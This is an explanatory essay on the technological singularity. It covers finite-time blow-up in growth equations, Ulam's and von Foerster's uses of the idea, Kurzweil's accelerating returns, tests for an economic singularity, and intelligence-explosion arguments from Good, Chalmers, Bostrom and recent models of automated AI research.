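# The technological singularity: from mathematical metaphor to intelligence explosion

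## What a singularity is and how the word came to technology

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technical progress, driven by machines more intelligent than people, becomes so fast that human history changes fundamentally. Mathematicians and physicists used the word first. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well behaved, for example by growing without limit. In physics, it is a breakdown of space and time, like the one general relativity predicts inside black holes. Writers on technology have drawn on both senses, often without saying which. They have used the word for at least three claims: that progress speeds up along a curve regular enough to extrapolate, that intelligent machines will design better machines in a runaway loop, and that nobody can foresee what comes after. These claims need different evidence, and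 a person can accept one without the others.

### Growth that reaches infinity at a date

Let A stand for the level of technology, however one chooses to measure it, and suppose that its rate of growth depends on the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^m

Here k is a positive constant. The growth exponent m sets how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth.

With m = 1, A grows at a rate proportional to its level, as money does at compound interest. The solution is exponential growth, A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. A doubles at regular intervals forever but is finite at every date. As a lecturer for MIT OpenCourseWare puts it, such a curve goes to infinity only at time infinity.

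With m = 2 the outcome is different. Rearranging gives dA/A² = k dt, and integrating from the start gives 1/A₀ − 1/A = kt, so that

A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t) = 1/(k(t* − t)), where t* = 1/(kA₀).

As t approaches t*, the denominator shrinks to zero and A passes every finite level. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, after the shape of the graph, and the date t* is a finite-time singularity. Suppose A₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, which puts t* at year 10:

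| Year | A with m = 1 | A with m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no value |

In the right-hand column, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. Infinitely many doublings fit into ten years because 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … adds up to 10. Growth from a higher starting level reaches infinity sooner. With k = 1, the mathematician McCuan finds that solutions starting at ½, 1 and 2 blow up at times 2, 1 and ½, respectively. Any exponent above 1 gives a finite t*, though it may be distant. With m = 1.01 and the same k and A₀ as in the table, t* is a thousand years away.

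The formula still produces numbers after t*, such as −10 in year 11, but they don't represent levels of technology. Goodman (2026) makes the general point in lecture notes on differential equations that the formula no longer represents the solution past the blow-up time. A real-world quantity must depart from the formula before t*, because nothing physical reaches infinity and some shortage will slow its growth first. A hyperbola that fits past data well is therefore evidence of how growth has been speeding up, but poor evidence that anything will become infinite.

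### Poles, essential singularities and event horizons

The hyperbolic solution above has a pole at t*, the simplest kind of singularity at which a function grows without limit. The full definitions apply to functions of a complex number z. Ustinovskiy (2019), in *Lecture 9*, gives 1/z as the basic example of a pole. Its size grows without limit as z approaches 0 from any direction, so the function is large everywhere close to the pole.

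At an essential singularity, by contrast, the function tends to no limit, finite or infinite. The standard example is e^(1/z) at z = 0, which grows towards infinity as z approaches 0 along the positive numbers and shrinks towards 0 as z approaches along the negative ones. By Picard's great theorem, a function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception, in every neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small. For e^(1/z) the exception is 0, so knowing that z is very near 0 tells you almost nothing about the function's value. *Isolated Singularities* (Campesato, 2020) gives a formula for the points where the function takes any other value. It equals 1, for instance, at 1/(2πi), 1/(4πi), 1/(6πi) and so on, a sequence that converges to 0.

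People also confuse two ideas about black holes, the singularity and the event horizon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), a spacetime singularity is a breakdown of spacetime itself, and it is misleading to picture it as a thing with a location. The path of an observer who fell into one would end after a finite time. The event horizon is the boundary of the region from which nothing escapes, not even light, so observers outside cannot learn what happens inside. Nothing need become infinite at the horizon, whereas general relativity breaks down at the singularity. Someone who describes the technological singularity as a wall that hides the future is using the idea of an event horizon.

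### Ulam's sentence

The technological use of the word is usually traced to an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped found game theory and computer science. He died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote the obituary for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life in its familiar form could not go on.

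This sentence is Ulam's paraphrase of a conversation he does not date, although later writers have often treated it as von Neumann's prediction. Just before it, Ulam puts a different remark of von Neumann's, that humanity might lose interest in science, in quotation marks. He uses none for the singularity sentence, so the word may have been either man's. Ulam does not mention intelligent machines here, although he describes von Neumann's work on computers and automata elsewhere in the memoir. When the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that von Neumann appeared to have ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect.

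It is harder to tell whether "essential" carried its technical meaning. Both men knew the term, and so did the memoir's first readers. A page later Ulam borrows another phrase from the same branch of mathematics when he says that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where it was first known. He took some care over that phrase, which reads "analytic prolongation" in the draft that survives in the correspondence of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). The singularity sentence already has its final wording there, though Ulam told Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the institute where von Neumann had worked, that he had written the draft in haste. All this makes a mathematical joke or allusion plausible, but "essential" is also an ordinary English adjective, and Ulam names no function or variable.

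A pole would be the right image for technology that grows without limit, whereas an essential singularity, taken strictly, suggests a future that does not continue the past and in which practically anything could happen. Ulam's sentence does not support either reading firmly enough to count as a forecast.

Von Neumann stated his own views much more fully in a 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, which describes a crisis caused by the limited size of the earth. Since the eighteenth century, he argues, faster machines and communications had mostly enlarged the area over which people acted rather than shortened the time things took, because human reaction times and habits fix the pace of most processes. Expansion worked as a safety factor by relieving the tensions of industrial growth, but by the 1950s the room for it was running out. Nuclear weapons could overwhelm any country before it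 devised a defence, and he expected that control of the climate, perhaps a few decades away, would entangle every nation's affairs with every other's.

He thought the crisis would probably grow far worse by 1980, which was as far ahead as he looked, and that "nobody can say" how it would end. He also warned that the political effects of new technology are unpredictable and that most first guesses about them are wrong. This is close in mood to Ulam's recollection, but von Neumann attributed the crisis to acceleration inside a closed space, and his essay doesn't describe any feedback from machine intelligence. He discussed automation at some length, including computers with 10,000 vacuum tubes, and expected people to use them for industrial control and economic planning. Since he saw no cure for progress, he thought people must rely on patience, flexibility and a long run of small correct decisions.

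### Two earlier versions

The singularity combines two ideas that are older than the computer: that machines will overtake people, and that history is speeding up towards a date. The English writer Samuel Butler proposed the first in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he sent under the name Cellarius to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines were evolving as animals had, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. People were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. Machines already helped to make other machines, but Butler thought true mechanical reproduction was a long way off and that machines would depend on people to reproduce until then. He wrote that their eventual supremacy was "simply a question of time", and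 ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

Butler's newspaper letter should not be read as a sober forecast. He later worked its theme into his novel *Erewhon*, and he told Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that the chapter on machines was meant to show how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition. He was explaining the novel, but the newspaper letter shares its argument. Butler's machines improve over "the course of ages", and although he marvels at their progress compared with that of animals, he never suggests a runaway process in which better machines shorten the next step.

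The American historian Henry Adams tried to calculate when accelerating thought would reach its limit. In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909 and printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's. A religious phase of 90,000 years gives a mechanical phase of 300, which he dated from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about seventeen and a half years follows, to 1917, and then an "ethereal" phase of about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, thought would reach that limit around 2025.

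Adams offered this half as a figure of speech and left the real formula to physicists. That was prudent, because the result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is also 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so the electric phase would last five years instead of seventeen. The series also never reaches a final date. Repeated square roots of a number above 1 shrink towards 1 but never fall below it, so if Adams had continued, the phases would have gone on forever, each lasting more than a year. He gets a final date only by stopping after the fourth phase. His intervals can look like the halving intervals in the hyperbolic example over the first few terms, but only the halving intervals add up to a finite time.

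### From Good to the three schools

Three writers developed the modern idea after Ulam. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 Vinge made superhuman intelligence the defining feature of the singularity and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He extrapolated trends in computing and other technologies and, according to LessWrong, predicted the singularity for 2045.

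By then people were using one name for several theses. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which one can date future inventions |
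| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Only an equal mind could foresee what they do, so the future after them is wholly unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Improved intelligence can be turned to improving intelligence further | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, and the ascent runs quickly to superintelligence |

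He held that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of AI more intelligent than people. The forecaster claims to foresee a world run by superior minds, something no one could do under the strong event-horizon thesis. The forecaster also assumes that the old curve still holds, although under the strong explosion thesis transistors would by then have replaced human neurons in setting the pace of progress. This second conflict goes back to von Neumann, whose 1955 argument rested entirely on human reaction times setting the pace.

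The remaining pair also conflict, though Yudkowsky does not say so explicitly. The claim that the ascent will be fast and will reach superintelligence before it meets physical limits is a prediction about a period that is supposed to be unpredictable. Strictly exponential curves, which the accelerating-change school favours, have no mathematical singularity at any date.

Futurists who called themselves Extropians once commonly defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest. Yudkowsky criticized this definition for naming a point on a curve without arguing why it matters. His claim that Vinge coined the word is less convincing, since Vinge himself quotes Ulam using it earlier. Vinge contributed the connection to superhuman intelligence.

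The contradictions also depend on how far a forecaster extends the curve. A forecaster who extrapolates hardware trends only up to the arrival of superhuman machines can consistently claim to know nothing about what follows. Vinge does this in his own essay. He uses the steady improvement of hardware to date the event, and says he has only analogies for what comes after it.

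## Growth curves that run towards infinity

To date a singularity, a forecaster needs a series of past measurements and a curve with a finite t* that fits them. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) tried this with world population in *Doomsday*, and their full title gave the result as Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. His date has now passed, so anyone can compare the whole forecast with what happened.

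### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and colleagues supposed that people are an exception because they communicate. A larger population can organise itself better against famine and disease, so its growth rate may rise with its size. In symbols, dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), where N is the number of people and a₀ and k are constants. This is the general growth equation with m = 1 + 1/k.

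They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and used least squares, a method that makes the squared errors as small as possible, to find the date and the constants together:

N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

When k is 0.99, m is about 2.01, so the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola. The estimates were typically within about 7% of the curve.

Taking reciprocals makes it easier to see where such a date comes from. If N = C/(t* − t), then 1/N is a straight line that reaches zero at t*. The world's population was about 1.65 billion in 1900 and 3 billion in 1960, which gives reciprocals of 0.606 and 0.333. The line dropped 0.273 in sixty years, and at that rate it would reach zero 73 years later, in 2033. But any two points on a rising series will give a date. The date means something only if later points stay on the line, and later populations did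 not. The same calculation from the populations of 2000 and 2023 gives a date of about 2100.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) put the world population at around 8.3 billion a month before that date.

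### When the fit failed, and why

The formula worked for more than thirty years. According to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population in 1994, about halfway to the date, was still slightly ahead of the formula's prediction. But Bradshaw (2026) finds that the link between more people and faster growth had already broken down during the 1950s, and that from 1962 the growth rate fell consistently as the population rose.

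The two dates are compatible. The formula implies annual growth of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), or 1.5% in 1960, 2.7% in 1990 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.3% by 2000. The population therefore grew faster than the formula implied for a while, and the surplus hid the slowdown until the 1990s. The failure was visible in the growth rate about twenty years before it showed in the totals.

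The immediate cause was a fall in births. The global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that more people produced more inventions, which supported still more people, until slower population growth broke the loop. He suggests that AI could restore the loop by letting money buy researchers directly.

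The stated error on the date was 5.5 years either way, giving a range of 2021 to 2032. That margin allows for scatter in the data but assumes that the equation is right. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) describes a later test in which Johansen and Sornette tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. A small change in the exponent can therefore move the date by a decade.

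Yakovenko's refit, with data up to 2023, puts the singularity in 2030, but he finds that this hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000. The slower curve that fits earlier history has its singularity in 3130. This weakens the 1960 paper's claim that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Elizabeth I to within 110. Instead of a singularity, Yakovenko predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. DeGeurin's figure is already higher than that, although Yakovenko used World Bank numbers, which are slightly lower than the United Nations'.

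Some of the paper was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster had also trained as a magician. In von Foerster's archive, MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found that the paper's best-known line, which says our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death", originally described humanity choking.

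The paper also had a serious purpose. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, calls it a tongue-in-cheek argument for acting on population before the planet's limits did. It does end by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The birth rate later fell by about that much without such a mechanism. Rocha also thinks von Foerster meant to show that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself. The paper gives less support to that reading, since it claims to predict doomsday to within about ten years.

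### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil based his forecast on machines instead of people. He set out his "law of accelerating returns" in a 2001 essay and expanded it in *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that progress speeds up because people use each generation of technology to build the next. In his account, a single technology follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, climbs steeply and levels off near a limit. As one technology approaches its limit, another takes over with its own S-curve, and overall growth remains at least exponential.

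His main evidence is a century-long chart of the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy, covering five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He estimates that the doubling time shrank from three years early in the century to about one by its end. Other measurements support the general trend. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014.

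Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from setting a threshold on this curve. He estimated that $1,000 would then buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as many as he attributed to all human brains together. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so if that much were spent on computing each year, each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. The curve has no special feature at a billion, and at one doubling a year, a threshold of a million would bring the date forward by about ten years, because a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings.

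Nor does the growth equation he preferred have a singularity:

dA/dt = kA log A

Dividing both sides by A shows that log A (the natural logarithm) grows at a rate proportional to itself. So log A grows exponentially, and A grows double-exponentially:

A(t) = A₀^(e^(kt))

With k = 0.1 per year, log A doubles about every seven years, so A squares itself over the same period. Starting at 10, A reaches 100 after seven years, 10,000 after fourteen and 100 million after twenty-one. A eventually grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite at every date.

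*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a general test for whether a growth curve reaches infinity in finite time. If dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. For f = kA², the integral is 1/(kA₀), the finite t* of the hyperbola. For f = kA log A, the time needed to reach a level A grows like log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but without limit, so A never reaches infinity.

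Ord thinks this form is plausible if A counts researchers and each gains a little from the others' work, in proportion to log A. He found that Kurzweil had defended it in the same way in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil preferred it because it avoids the vertical asymptote, and he found it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come from "a finite world". One weakness, which the equation shares with Henry Adams's square roots, is that it depends on the unit of measurement. Growth stops at A = 1, where the logarithm is zero, and changing the units changes which level of technology counts as 1.

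### Milestones and inventions per head

Kurzweil plotted major events, from the origin of life to the computer, and found that the gaps between them shrank steadily towards the present. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had assembled much of the data, argued in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) that an S-curve could describe the milestones as well as an exponential could. On the S-curve, the present lies near the midpoint, where change is fastest, and a slowdown follows. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so data from before the slowdown cannot show where the curve will level off.

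The choice of milestones is an even bigger difficulty. Recent events are more familiar and seem more important, so a historian might choose events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them shrink from 9,000 years to 900 and then 90, converging on the historian's own date. A historian in 1800 who chose events in the same way would have found history converging on 1800. Kurzweil responded by combining fifteen lists by different compilers, including encyclopedias and museums. That guards against one person's taste, but the lists were all compiled in roughly the same period, so they could share the bias towards recent events.

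The physicist Jonathan Huebner found the opposite trend in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005). He counted the important innovations listed in a history of science and technology and divided each period's total by world population. The rate peaked in 1873, and American patents per head peaked in the 1910s. He concluded that technology was approaching an economic limit or a limit of the human brain.

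Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary, a charge that applies equally to his own milestones. The futurist John Smart replied that much modern innovation happens inside machines and products, where compilers of such lists don't notice it. The decline Huebner found is also in innovations per person. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so the total number of innovations could have kept rising while the rate per person fell. His result counts against the idea that each additional person adds as much new technology as the last, but we can infer much less from it about a future in which machines do the inventing.

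The argument over the computing curve itself was about how far to trust a long trend. The economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book in a blog post, *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005). One reader, Tyler Emerson, argued that only extraordinary evidence could justify expecting a century-old trend to slow, and another replied that plenty of things go on for hundreds of years and then stop. Emerson also reported that Kurzweil had most confidence in carbon nanotubes as the sixth technology. Two decades later, computers still run on silicon integrated circuits, which manufacturers have kept improving.

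### The world economy

If technology is accelerating in a way that matters to most people, economic output should eventually show it. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) looked for this acceleration in estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces) over many millennia. He found that growth was faster than exponential, and the curve he fitted reaches infinity in finite time.

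Roodman then modelled growth with random shocks that continually affect output. Their effects persist because a larger economy grows faster. The shocks can bring the explosion forward or delay it, so the model yields a range of dates, with even odds of an explosion by 2047. Roodman found that an explosion was still inevitable within the model.

For most of history, though, estimates of world output are little more than population estimates multiplied by an income near subsistence, so the ancient part of Roodman's curve relies on much the same evidence as von Foerster's. The curve also implies that growth should speed up, but the world economy grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and only about 3% in the 2010s. Roodman's random shocks change the size of the economy at a given time but leave the feedback intact, and the hyperbolic growth that von Foerster described ended because the feedback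 broke.

### Substitution and the knife-edge

In a post titled *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), Quiggin argued that even if computing improves as fast as Kurzweil expected, the rest of the economy may not follow. A doubling every two years makes computers about a thousand times better over twenty years. People might use them for much the same things as before, at almost no cost, in which case computing would gradually stop contributing to growth. Or digital methods might displace older ones in one industry after another, and each industry would begin to improve at the pace of computing. In communications, he wrote, the rate of technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990.

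The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which is the percentage rise in the amount people buy when its price falls by 1%. Suppose the price falls a thousandfold:

| Elasticity | Amount of computation bought | Spending on computation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 32 times | falls to 3% of its old level |
| 1 | up 1,000 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | up about 32,000 times | up 32 times |

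If the elasticity is below 1, computing shrinks as a share of the economy until further improvements hardly affect growth. If it is above 1, computing's share keeps rising and pulls overall growth up towards computing's own rate. Steady growth of around 3% continues only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, which is why Quiggin called the result a knife-edge. He judged it to be a bit above 1, and suggested it might stay near there because, in problems like weather forecasting, each equal gain in accuracy may need a multiple of the computing power used for the last.

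Nordhaus showed that a stronger result requires substitution in production as well as consumption. If consumers merely shift their spending towards digital goods, growth can rise only to the rate of the digital sector. If computers can replace labour in making things, including more computers, the growth rate can keep rising. This depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch from labour to computing as computing gets cheaper. In his simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25, constant labour and capital productivity improving by 10% a year, growth stays moderate for decades and then rises sharply after about 70 years. With an elasticity below 1, growth in output per person tends to zero, however fast computers improve.

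Even this explosion does not reach infinity at a finite time t*. Once capital accounts for nearly all production, output is proportional to AK, where K is the stock of capital and A is its productivity. If people save a fixed fraction of output, the growth rate of K is proportional to A, which rises exponentially. K therefore grows double-exponentially, as technology does in Kurzweil's equation. For practical purposes, Nordhaus defines the economic singularity as growth above 20% a year.

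He then tested the theory on American data, mostly up to 2014 or 2015:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | Close to 1 |
| Faster productivity growth | Failed | Growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Passed | Up since 1990, but a century from the level needed |
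| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Failed | Overall ratio fell slowly |
| Rising share of information capital | Passed | More than a century from the level needed |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | Failed | No broad rise |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The two tests that pointed towards a singularity are weak evidence, because he had to extend slow trends for about a century to reach the levels at which growth takes off in his simulation.

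The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of these tests and adds others. In July 2026 it rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of an economic transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found no decisive evidence overall. Output and productivity growth were both neutral. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, which are closely related to the two tests that passed in 2017. But the lab compares current values with 2010 levels, so an old trend that continues at a steady pace can count as strong evidence. The lab also dropped the test of capital relative to output, arguing that highly productive machines would eventually lower that ratio. If so, the failure of that test, one of three that failed in Nordhaus's analysis, is weak evidence against an approaching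 singularity.

Quiggin reissued his argument on 29 November 2026 with a new introduction about AI. Tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and price their services, are becoming far cheaper, and demand for them is growing quickly. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) asks whether demand will grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. Superintelligent agents could arrive and take over the economy, but he finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave many others largely unchanged. In that case, investors would lose most of the money they have put into data centres.

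## The intelligence explosion: machines that design better machines

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on who designs the machines, whereas Quiggin's knife-edge depends on how much computation people buy as it gets cheaper. Good's argument therefore doesn't rely on extrapolating a past trend. Good had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that this would clearly set off an "explosion". Machines would then take over every problem in science and technology. The result might be utopia or human extinction, so he thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving people.

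### Good's argument

The better-known version of Good's argument is in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

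Good's premises do support an unending series of improvements. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can design, and it is a better designer than people are, it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. But this doesn't establish how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If a machine is ten times as good at design as its predecessor but faces a problem twenty times as hard, the next step takes twice as long. If that pattern continues, machines keep improving forever while progress slows down, a possibility Good overlooks when he writes "unquestionably".

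### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument so that anyone who rejected it would have to say which premise was wrong. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, divided the ascent into three levels:

| Level | Definition | Why Chalmers expects it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | At least as intelligent as an average person | Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and people may learn to simulate a brain |
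| AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent person | People can usually improve a method that has produced a working program |
| AI++ | As far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse | Each system can design a better one |

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first level and decades for each of the others. All three premises hold only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. War or a shortage of resources could do this, but he thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation or a decision to prevent the research, such as a law against it.

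The step to AI++ relies on what he called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, fifty generations multiply intelligence by 117. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, even infinitely many generations add only about 21% in total.

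The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains like this one reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument already ruled out such a series, because he had defined each new system as exceeding its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. This answers McDermott's logical objection but shifts the dispute to the premise that systems will keep improving by at least that amount. Chalmers acknowledged that his case might depend largely on proportionality, and regretted that none of his 26 commentators had focused on it.

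His own evidence for the thesis was that small differences in ability can have large effects. Turing helped to invent the computer, he argued, while an average person would have designed nothing important. But this compares two designers facing the same problem and doesn't show how much harder the next problem becomes once someone has solved the first. Chalmers also repeated a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" trains even better teachers and sets off a teaching explosion. Few people expect that to happen, since pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. Anyone arguing for an intelligence explosion has to explain why machine design doesn't face a similar limit.

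### Takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a question about rates in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. As a machine takes over its own development, its growing intelligence adds to the effort. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, m is 2 and the equation has a finite-time singularity. If recalcitrance rises faster than effort, each year brings a smaller gain than the last.

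Bostrom called the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff". He classed it as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. People who accept Good's premises can therefore still disagree about whether anyone will have time to react.

A takeoff can be dangerous without a singularity. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's progress.

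### The feedback equation

Economists had already built a model with a similar ratio in it. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed that the level of technology, A, grows according to

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that reflects their productivity. The exponent λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress. Jones assumed that it is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ/A^β, with research effort on top and difficulty underneath.

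Now suppose that AI does all the research. If A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the amount of computing hardware, the research workforce is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C held constant, this is the general growth equation with m = 1 + λ − β. It has a finite-time singularity when λ > β, that is, when r = λ/β > 1.

The ratio r is also the number of doublings of A that each doubling of the workforce supports, because A grows steadily only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. Under full automation, every doubling of A doubles the workforce too. If r is 1.4, each doubling of A therefore leads to 1.4 more and the loop speeds up, while at 0.7 it slows down.

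In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) put numbers into this equation. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes both m and r about 1.39.

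Once AI has fully automated the research, the first doubling of A takes four and a half months at the recent pace of software improvement. Each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress is more than ten times faster than at the start. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate that the same curve reaches infinity at 19 months. Chan and colleagues regard infinite progress as impossible and as a sign that the model breaks down.

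### How λ can exceed 1

These results depend heavily on λ. With β at 1.01, Jones's upper limit of λ = 1 gives r = 0.99, and there is no explosion. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so the average researcher becomes more productive as the field grows. That could happen if specialization and shared tools help researchers more than duplicated work hurts them.

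But the number may also be too high. Computing power grew rapidly alongside the research workforce, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress attributed to software research may have come from hardware. Suppose the true exponents for researchers and computing power are both 0.7. When the number of researchers and the amount of computing power both double, progress becomes 2^1.4 times as fast, and anyone who counts only the researchers will conclude that λ is 1.4. In an explosion driven by software alone, computing power stays fixed, so the relevant λ is 0.7 and r is only 0.69.

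Ho and Whitfill also measured the workforce by counting authors who had published in each subfield, which leaves out contributions from neighbouring subfields. Their 90% credible intervals for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three span the threshold.

Other omissions could make r too low. Most estimates ignore improvements after a model's initial training, including better tools. The equation also treats a more capable system as equivalent to a larger number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. If numbers cannot replace talent, capability gains matter more than the equation implies, and efficiency gains matter less. Ord therefore calls this kind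 of model a "labour explosion", and notes that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

### More than one loop

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one raises productivity in others, while higher economic output funds more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if software research does not pass the threshold on its own.

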